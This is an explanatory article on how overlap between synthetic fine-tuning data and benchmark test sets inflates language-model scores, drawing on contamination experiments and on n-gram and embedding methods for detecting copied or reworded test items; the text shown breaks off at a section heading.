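# Overlap between synthetic fine-tuning data and test benchmarks: how it inflates language-model scores and how embedding plots are used to check for it

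## What overlap between training data and a test is, and how synthetic data produce it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare language models. A typical example is GSM8K, which recurs throughout the research on this subject. It contains about 8,800 grade-school arithmetic word problems written by people, each with a worked solution and a whole-number answer. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) gives the usual division into about 7,400 problems that anyone may train on (the training split) and 1,300 reserved for testing (the test split). A model's score is the share of test problems it answers correctly. Readers take this score as a measure of how well the model handles grade-school arithmetic in questions it has never seen.

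A language model first learns from a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains it further on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with worked answers, to make it better at some kind of task. These examples are expensive when people write them. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) say in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* that a single programming example can cost dozens of US dollars. Developers therefore have another language model write many of them. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher, the model trained on them is called the student, and the examples are called synthetic data.

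Overlap is any resemblance between training examples and test items. A model trained on the test questions, or on questions close enough to them, can score well without being equally good at new questions that test the same ability. Inflation is the part of the score that does not carry over to those new questions.

### Four degrees of overlap

One GSM8K test question, which Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, runs roughly as follows. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make daily? (Nine eggs are left, so $18.) Training data can resemble this question more or less closely:

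| Degree of overlap | What the training data contain | What they share with the test item |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The ducks question word for word, up to formatting | Everything, including the answer |
| Semantic duplicate | A grocer gets 16 melons each morning, keeps three, puts four in a fruit salad and sells the others at $2 apiece. What does she take in per day? | The whole calculation |
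| Benchmark-adjacent data | A cyclist rides for two hours at 12 miles an hour, rests, then covers half that distance again. How far does she ride? | Type, format and difficulty |
| Shared topic | A paragraph on how smallholders price eggs at a farmers' market | Subject matter |

Semantic duplicates are the hardest kind of overlap to define. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The relation is therefore not always symmetric. A training problem that asks for Janet's weekly profit after the cost of feed counts because it contains the daily calculation the test item asks for. A problem that asks only how many eggs remain after breakfast and baking does not count, because the student would still have to work out the money.

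Yang and colleagues also found a pair of questions that they were unsure whether to count as contamination. In a GSM8K test question, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. Given Emil's current age, the solver must find the sum of his father's and brother's current ages. Another question in GSM8K is the same puzzle with different numbers, about Diane, Alex and Allison. The answers differ (50 and 47), so memorizing one does not give the other, but the method is identical. The pair is a semantic duplicate by the functional definition, because anyone who has learned to solve Diane's problem can solve Emil's.

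### How synthetic data come to resemble a test

If a developer repeatedly asks a teacher model for arithmetic problems with nothing else in the prompt, the problems tend to be repetitive. The common remedy is to include an existing question as a seed and ask for a similar one. Using seeds from a benchmark's test split leaks test content into the training data, but using seeds from its training split is accepted practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with open training data, describes a dataset called TinyMATH that was made this way. A model wrote 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. But the two splits of a benchmark come from the same source and can contain similar questions. Yang and colleagues found 79 MATH test problems with a reworded version in the training split. For instance, both splits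 ask how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11. With 100 variants of each, the reworded versions alone could produce several thousand examples close to a test problem, before any filtering.

Test items can also become seeds by accident. Matton and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and found each prompt at least 43 times. Starcoder2-Instruct, one of the synthetic datasets they examined, was generated from code sampled from GitHub.

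Rewriting keeps more of the original than seeding does. *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rework the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. One question asks what James pays for five packs of beef, each weighing 4 pounds, at $5.50 a pound. GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded questions like this several times, and Yu and colleagues kept a rewording only if the model's solution to it still reached the known answer, here $110. They also reversed questions, so that James buys x packs for $110 and the task is to find x. Together with extra worked solutions to the original questions, this turned 7,473 GSM8K training questions into 240,000 examples. The answer check was meant to keep out errors, but it also favours rewordings that stay close to the source. The rewordings that pass are largely semantic duplicates of *training* questions, so their similarity to the test questions depends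 on how similar the two splits already were. *AgenticMath* (2025) takes a similar approach, with six rephrased variants of each seed problem.

A teacher model whose training data included the test may reproduce test questions without being given them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a pretrained model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, that answered one HumanEval task and then wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a typing error from the original. A developer who used such a model to produce programming exercises could receive test items without asking for them. The source of the overlap is usually less clear. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding instructions written by an OpenAI model. One of them asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The teacher may have reproduced that task from its training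 data, or it may have generated such an elementary exercise independently.

Knowledge of a test can apparently pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the student's training text does not resemble the test. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on test questions, then used an unrelated dataset to train students to imitate the teachers' numerical outputs for each possible answer. The students' scores on the original test rose. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found a similar effect when the student saw only text written by the teacher. A small student trained on a contaminated teacher's replies to general instructions gained about five percentage points, or some ten questions, on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. The same student gained nothing from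 a clean teacher's replies. When the teacher wrote only sequences of numbers, the advantage over the clean teacher shrank to about three questions, too few to be reliable evidence of an effect. If the effect is general, comparing the training text with the test will miss it, and a developer would have to know what the teacher had trained on.

Developers can imitate a benchmark's format without using any test items. For a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the *Olmo 3* developers had a model turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions in seven task formats. They had another model write questions about Wikipedia passages, under constraints inspired by the instructions given to human annotators of reading-comprehension datasets. Selecting data by benchmark score then adds to the resemblance. For mathematics, they considered 25 data sources, ran 80 short training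 trials, compared the benchmark scores and kept five sources. Even if each source is unobjectionable on its own, a mixture selected this way will probably favor whatever the benchmarks reward.

### Benchmaxxing and benchleaking

Two terms from the 2026 literature distinguish these routes by whether test items enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* defines benchleaking as training on a benchmark's own test examples, so that the score reflects recall. Benchmaxxing means optimizing for a benchmark without its test examples, by synthesizing similar questions, tuning the model to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues use "benchmaxxing" more narrowly, for training on synthetic data that are similar to the benchmark but do not contain the test set.

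Distinguishing leakage from benchmaxxing is useful because they leave different evidence. A model trained on leaked test items may reproduce test questions that were not in its prompt. A benchmaxxed model has not been trained on those questions, so the sign to look for is a high score that drops on altered or newly written versions of the test.

Reworded test items don't fit this scheme well. The matching rule in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* requires the complete question and the reference answer, and it ignores only differences in capitalization and spacing. A model trained on the melon question would pass that check, but calling this benchmaxxing would be too lenient, because the training data contained the substance of a specific test item. The broader term leakage, or contamination, covers both exact and semantic duplicates, whether or not they were included deliberately, but excludes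 benchmark-adjacent data. Matton and colleagues point out that deliberate and accidental contamination have the same net effect on a score's usefulness.

### Putting a number on resemblance

A search for shared strings of words will miss the melon question, which has little in common with the ducks question apart from its numbers. Researchers therefore turn to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when each list is drawn as an arrow from the origin:

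cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose the ducks question has the embedding (3, 4) and the melon question has (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Compared with the ducks question, a text at (6, 8) would score 1, because its arrow is longer but points the same way, and a text at (4, −3) would score 0.

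A text's nearest neighbour is the text in the other collection with the highest cosine similarity to it. The measured overlap depends on which collection the search starts from. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) looks for the benchmark item closest to each synthetic example, while Spiesberger and colleagues look for the training examples closest to each benchmark item. Suppose a million training examples include one reworded copy of each of 100 test items. Every test item then has a close match, but only one training example in ten thousand does, so the overlap seems negligible when counted from the training side.

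A projection is a two-dimensional plot of embeddings in which each text is a dot, and nearby dots should be texts with similar embeddings. People usually use t-SNE or UMAP to make one.

### Coverage or leakage

Training data have coverage of a benchmark if they contain examples of the kinds of task that the benchmark samples, without its particular items. Coverage is desirable in data meant to teach arithmetic, for example, but it can look the same as leakage. Matton and colleagues embedded the prompts of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and compared them with their nearest neighbours in two synthetic datasets. They found widespread similarity and offered two explanations without deciding between them. Test items might have leaked in, for instance as examples in the teacher's prompt. Or the similarity might have arisen because there are only so many short, self-contained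 programming problems of the kind that interviewers ask, and one of the datasets had 110,000 examples.

The same doubt applies to GSM8K. Its problems take between two and eight steps and use only the four basic operations, so a large enough set of word problems, even one written without copying, will eventually include one that matches a test item, for example by subtracting two numbers from a third and multiplying by a price. Such an accidental match still counts as leakage here, because it prepares the student model for the test item as well as a deliberate copy would. A similarity score cannot identify these matches by itself, so a person or a model has to read the pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues sampled training texts from the 0.1% most similar to each MBPP item and had a language model judge the pairs, about 40% were semantic duplicates. The rest were only close in embedding space.

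### Overlap, gain and meaning

When a score looks suspicious, there are three separate questions to settle, namely whether the training data overlap with the test, whether the overlap raised the score, and whether the score still measures the intended ability. Evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. Matton and colleagues have some evidence on each. Their embedding comparison showed that evol-instruct, a synthetic dataset of programming questions, lay close to HumanEval. When they added it to the fine-tuning data of a model from the company Cohere, the model's HumanEval score rose. Overlap could explain the rise, but training on 110,000 programming examples might also have made the model better at programming in general. The model's score did not change on LBPP, a set of 161 new Python problems that they had commissioned from human annotators, which suggests that the gain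 was specific to problems like HumanEval's. But LBPP is also harder, so a modest improvement in general programming ability might not have raised the score.

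## How much each kind of overlap raises a score

Researchers measure how overlap affects a score by adding a known amount of it to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model trained without it. Yang and colleagues ran a well-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. They used a language model to reword the questions of three benchmarks, then fine-tuned Llama 2 and CodeLlama, two model families from Meta, on the reworded versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 54.8% to 85.9% when both the questions and the answer options were reworded. On GSM8K, it rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on the original GSM8K test questions gave 100%, less than five points higher than training on the reworded ones.

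Training on translated test items raised scores less than training on reworded ones, especially for code. Llama 2 13B still reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on questions and options translated into Chinese. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on solutions translated into C.

Much more capable models have long since replaced these, and a model that already answers nine in ten GSM8K questions correctly cannot gain 67 points. The design was also extreme, because the training data covered the whole test and, on MMLU, the models went through that data 16 times. Yang and colleagues gave the original Llama 2 models five worked examples in the prompt and the fine-tuned ones none, but that probably explains little of such a large difference. More seriously, they held no questions back, so we cannot tell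 whether the models had learned any arithmetic or only these particular problems.

### Exact copies during pretraining

Test items can also enter during pretraining, where far more unrelated text surrounds them. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set added. Most earlier experiments had used multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rate one short option above the others, whereas MATH requires a full written solution. A model reciting a solution from memory can depart from the memorized text partway through.

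Adding up to ten copies of the test problems to the training data had almost no effect on the score. At around 100 copies, roughly 2% of the training text for the largest model, the score rose sharply, and with the most copies it reached its ceiling. The gain came only from recitation. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of the uncontaminated models, and the largest model solved at most two problems in 5,000. But models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so the copies had no existing ability to improve. A larger model might have transferred more of the gain to the altered problems.

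The recitation also depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score at 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, presumably because a single different word can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution.

Small doses did leave a trace, though not in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the more probable the model finds each next word. They fitted it with the formula

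L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computation spent on training, R is the number of copies, and C₀ and α are fitted constants for each R. E is the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows without limit. With no copies the floor was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this formula one copy was worth more than unlimited training on clean text. That is a long extrapolation from models spanning a tenfold range of sizes. Still, it suggests that leakage changes what a model has stored well before it changes how many problems the model gets right.

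In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) examine whether later training erases that stored knowledge. They continued pretraining existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply after this exposure and then fell. By the end, their lead over the clean versions was close to zero, so a comparison at that point would have made the leak look harmless.

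Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training splits, and the contaminated models regained their lead. It was above two points in nearly every case and reached four in one. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, the contaminated models gained an extra lead only on the leaked tests. The other training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. After GRPO, the contaminated models also had a smaller lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models learned something general from the leaked items. HumanEval is the better evidence, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions and a lead there could partly reflect the leak itself. Their error bars leave out variation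 between training runs, which could matter for gaps of two to four points.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they fine-tuned their models on the MATH training split, those that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test improved on it, and five copies falls in that range. Models that had seen more than ten copies got worse, apparently because they forgot what they had memorized. A contaminated model can also get worse and still score higher than an otherwise identical clean model.

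### Duplicates of half a test

Spiesberger and colleagues tested models on held-back questions, which the 2023 experiment did not do. They split each benchmark in two, fine-tuned a model on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen half), and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark, a different test meant to measure the same ability. If scores rise only on the seen half, the model has probably memorized items. If scores rise on both halves but not on the control, the researchers call the result shallow generalization.

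The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the step-by-step reasoning in the training answers. Besides MBPP, the experiments used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, which were generated from trees of clues, and 1,000 grid puzzles from ZebraLogic, in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which attribute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its "nearest non-duplicates" are the texts in Olmo 3's training data that were closest to the benchmark in embedding space without duplicating any item.

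| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (control: TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates, two sources | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (control: ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
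| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates, four kinds | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (control: HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Nearest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, so training on a version of a particular mystery gave no measurable advantage on that mystery. The result was the same whether the duplicate retold the same clue tree in a new story or changed every branch belonging to the innocent suspect. The model must have learned something that all these stories share, perhaps the way they lay out means, motive and opportunity. It would probably improve as much on new mysteries from the same generator, so only a test from another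 source could show that the gain is shallow.

TrueDetective is a poor control for MuSR, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before any fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 24%. On a test this hard, the score could stay flat even if the model had become somewhat better at solving mysteries.

Exact duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy on both halves, but reworded ones had little effect. Shuffling the clues, swapping the categories (colours became shapes, for instance) and paraphrasing the text together lowered accuracy by more than eight points, possibly because the teacher's reasoning changed along with the puzzles and became too different from the form of the test. The results are also hard to interpret because at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not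 new to the model. The control, ARC-Challenge, doesn't help much because it consists of science questions.

MBPP shows a different pattern again. Exact duplicates raised the seen half by 16.6 points and barely moved the unseen half, as memorization would. Semantic duplicates raised both halves by seven to nine points and HumanEval, the control, by almost twelve. This looks like the opposite of shallow generalization, since the control gained more than the benchmark. One plausible reason is that the duplicates included several differently built solutions to each task, and training on these may improve programming in general. The numbers are noisy, however. If the measurements are treated as independent, the gain on the unseen half is about one and a half standard errors and the HumanEval gain is a little over two. Olmo 3 had also already been trained on duplicates of every MBPP test item before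 the experiment began.

All of these runs used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training the whole model might produce larger or smaller gains.

In these runs the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion. They had found that about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP item duplicate it, which amounts to 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 examples. To apply this rate to MuSR, they mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 seen mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data, for 10,000 examples in all, and compared the result with a model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher on the unseen mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for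 Qwen3.5-9B. On the seen mysteries they scored 13 to 17 points higher.

The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing of the three. After five passes, its two versions did equally well on the unseen mysteries, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The Qwen models already had a gap after five passes.

It is debatable whether the experiment used a realistic amount of duplication. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are common beginner programming exercises, whereas the search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of MuSR. Because the experiment duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, MuSR-like stories made up 5% of its data. That share is unlikely to occur by accident, but a developer generating practice data in the style of a benchmark could easily reach it.

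### Benchmark-adjacent data

The training data were benchmark-adjacent for the unseen half of MuSR, because they duplicated none of its items. Thankaraj and colleagues studied benchmark-adjacent data in models of several sizes and found that training on such data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test set itself.

Their measure, the Inflation Score, needs a second test that the synthetic data do not imitate but that calls for the same ability. It is the amount by which adding the synthetic data widens the gap between the two tests:

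Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

Here B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out test. The subscript 1 marks the model trained with the synthetic data, and 0 marks the model trained without it. Suppose a model scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out test without the synthetic data, and 70% and 50% with it. The Inflation Score is (70 − 50) − (40 − 38) = 18 points, because 12 of the 30 points gained on the benchmark carried over to the held-out test. Kocyigit and Yildirim do the same arithmetic when they subtract a contaminated model's lead on GSMPlus from its lead on GSM8K.

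The calculation is less reliable when the two tests are poorly matched. If the held-out test is harder, as with LBPP, a real improvement can look like inflation.

Thankaraj and colleagues also wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. For example, the question about Janet's ducks might become one about a workshop that makes 16 valves a day, scraps three, keeps four as spares and sells the rest at $2 each. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. Since the calculations are the same, these models apparently relied on the wording or subject matter of GSM8K questions. An audit of 46 publicly downloadable models showed similar patterns.

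*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a comparable drop in two recent models working as coding agents. On 89 software tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, when the requirements or starting code changed slightly. Some of the drop may not be inflation, because the changes may have made the tasks harder and the comparison includes no model known to be free of benchmark-adjacent training.

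In two fine-tuning experiments, being closer to a benchmark in embedding space did not make training texts raise its score more. In Spiesberger and colleagues' table, training on the nearest non-duplicates left MuSR and MBPP scores about the same and lowered ZebraLogic by 14 points. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, fine-tuning on text written by a Qwen model had raised GSM8K scores. To test whether the texts most like GSM8K were responsible, the researchers split the data at a cosine similarity of 0.35 to the closest GSM8K item and trained separate models on the two parts. Both parts raised scores by almost the same amount.

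Much of the conflict can be explained by what the "near" texts were. For MuSR, the highest similarity in Olmo 3's data was around 0.4, and a manual check found nothing resembling a MuSR problem. The nearest texts for ZebraLogic were mostly logic puzzles, but far easier ones. The 0.35 threshold was also low, so that experiment is weak evidence about texts that closely resemble GSM8K questions. None of these texts combined the benchmark's format, difficulty and kind of solution, whereas data generated to imitate a benchmark have all three.

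Thankaraj and colleagues also found, consistent with this reading, that gradient similarity detected benchmark-adjacent training better than embedding similarity did, though imperfectly. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change each of the model's parameters, so two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if their subjects differ.

The small change in the MBPP score is harder to explain, because the benchmark's neighbours in Olmo 3's data include many real programming exercises. The model may have already learned all it could from such exercises. Noise may also have hidden a larger gain, since the measured change was +2.4 points and the true one could have been several points higher. Training on two sets of exercises equally close to MBPP in embedding space, with only one written to imitate it, would help to separate these explanations.

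Synthetic training data can closely match a test's subject without inflating scores. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic physics problems. The researchers tested it on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, which the model or its teacher might have seen, and on TPBench, a private set written by people. Scores rose by 5.6 and 5.9 points on the public sets and by 5.7 on the private one. If leakage had produced the gains, the gain on the private set should have been smaller.

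### Is training for the task a fault?

So far, a gain that stays within one benchmark has counted as a defect, but many developers would disagree. Benchmarks are samples of the particular tasks people want models to do, so it seems perverse to keep a model from practising those tasks.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, accept most of this. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training, from adding question-and-answer data to choosing a data mixture by its benchmark results, and they say it is "not a malpractice". Their complaint is that it spoils comparisons between models. They took 56 pretrained models and fitted each benchmark's scores with

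A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on pretraining, cₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

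Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

A further experiment makes it less likely that the newer models led because they had memorized test items. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed as in MMLU, the newer models had a large lead. This fits skill at multiple choice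 better than memorization, which should have helped in both formats.

The newer models can handle arithmetic word problems without further training, which makes them more useful than a model that first needs 600,000 practice problems. But the 19 points were not evidence of a better way to pretrain models, though a leaderboard reader might have taken them that way.

Apple researchers tested the developers' case directly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by embedding similarity to the training examples of ten standard benchmarks and pretrained models on the top 10%. This matched the average score of the best existing selection methods on those benchmarks with 35% to 55% of the computation. Leakage played almost no part. Models scored 62.4% when documents were ranked by similarity to the test questions and 62.3% when they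 were ranked by similarity to the training questions. Removing documents that shared long strings of words with the test lowered the score by 0.2 points. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest benchmark example. So choosing a tenth of the web by its resemblance to a benchmark can raise scores even when the resemblance is weak, although the nearest texts had no effect in the fine-tuning experiments.

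Choosing training data to match the targeted tests lowered scores on other tests. The researchers pretrained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the ten standard benchmarks they had targeted and on 39 others. The model trained on matched data scored 66.5% on the ten, compared with 64.8% for a model whose data was chosen with an existing general-purpose filter. On the other 39, it scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the general-purpose model. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Matching a narrower set of tests lowered other scores more. In smaller runs, training on data chosen to match only HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gave an MMLU score of 28.7%, close to guessing, while training on data chosen for MMLU gave 53.0%.

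The same experiments also support the developers. When the researchers chose training data to target the 39 other benchmarks instead of the ten standard ones, the model still scored 65.0% on those ten, the same as with the general-purpose filter. Targeting one to five benchmarks brought little benefit on tests outside the target set, but each benchmark added after that tended to help. Training toward benchmarks seems to do the least damage when it targets many different ones.

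Spiesberger and colleagues raise the most general form of the objection to their own work, which is that developers may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, because they can include every common task in the training data. Models might then be useful even if their generalization were largely shallow. They grant that this position is valid, but reply that anyone who takes it should openly state that training and test data are no longer strictly separate, as test scores usually assume. They add that even a model that fills the gaps between its training examples perfectly may not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle problems unlike any of them.

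## Searching the training data for copies and rewordings of test items

Anyone with both the training data and the test can check directly for overlap. A full search has three steps. First, text matching finds training examples that share long runs of words with a test item. Next, an embedding search finds the training examples closest in meaning to each item, whatever their wording. Finally, a person or a language model reads the closest pairs and decides which are duplicates.

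Developers often stop after text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published procedures for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every method the developers named was a form of text matching. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a search by meaning, and it gave no details.

### Matching text

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Yang and colleagues write that OpenAI treated a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4. Checking for such matches takes little computation even on very large datasets, because a program can index the test's n-grams and look up the training data's n-grams in that index.

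Light rewording is enough to get a test item past both rules. Yang and colleagues print a reworded version of the ducks question that keeps Janet, the ducks and all the numbers. The original has 52 words and therefore 40 overlapping 13-grams, none of which appears in the reworded version. The two versions share at most four words in a row, in "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market". Their longest shared run of characters is about 25, half of what the GPT-4 rule requires.

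A search for 4-grams would catch this rewording, but it would also flag every page about selling something at the farmers' market. Many developers now use 8-grams. An 8-gram search barely catches the pair of age puzzles about Emil and Diane, because the phrase they share, "what is the sum of the ages of", is exactly eight words long. Many unrelated age puzzles contain the same phrase. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, therefore give rare n-grams more weight than common ones and require short test items to match more closely than long ones.

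Multiple-choice tests produce another kind of false match, between different questions that share the same answer options. Yang and colleagues give two MMLU questions on group theory, one about groups whose order is the square of a prime and one about groups of order 42. Each presents two statements and asks which are true, so both have the same options (true and true, false and false, and so on). Counting the option letters, this makes twelve identical words in a row, enough for a 10-gram search to report a match. *Olmo 3* reduces such errors by matching questions, answers and reading passages separately. It relies mainly on the question and compares full answers instead of letters.

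The search also needs a rule for turning matches into a score. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two versions of the ducks question share 2 of 97 distinct 4-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.02. Jaccard similarity is also low when a short test item is contained in a long document. If the original ducks question appeared word for word in a 2,000-word web page, the two texts would share 45 of 1,993 8-grams, which again gives 0.02. Coverage, the share of the test item's n-grams that occur in the training text, would be 1 in that case.

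*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares several other scores. Counting matching n-grams favours unbroken runs, because sixteen matching tokens in a row contain nine 8-grams, while two separate runs of eight contain two. Counting matching tokens gives 16 in both cases. A more tolerant score starts from a shared run of eight tokens and extends it in both directions past a limited number of mismatches. It can find an item in which somebody changed a name or a number, but not the reworded ducks question, which shares no run of eight tokens with the original.

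### How much text matching misses

In Yang and colleagues' tests, a 10-gram search caught none of the reworded MMLU and HumanEval items. Their procedure partly guaranteed this result, since the model had to try again whenever a similar check still detected the rewording. Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested published procedures on duplicates already in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the percentage of these duplicate pairs that each method would have removed, for MBPP and for CodeForces, a set of 468 competitive-programming problems. MinHash is a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity.

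| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, cut-off 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

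The Olmo 3 developers had filtered part of this data before the count, which removed some of the copies that text matching catches best. The percentages would probably be higher on unfiltered data.

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the duplicate pairs by type. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs restated or paraphrased the test item in the same language. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two items had different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm.

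A string search is unlikely to find those, and some programmers would dispute that they are all duplicates. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example is a textbook exercise that asks for the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the same algorithm solves both. The exercise does prepare a model for the test item, but any programming course would include it. Under a narrower definition of a duplicate, text matching would miss fewer of them.

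Text matching is still worth running because exact copies do end up in training data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. It also catches near-copies. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented fine-tuning project, found that 8-gram matching identified mathematics problems that differed from test items only in their numbers.

### Reading a near-zero overlap score

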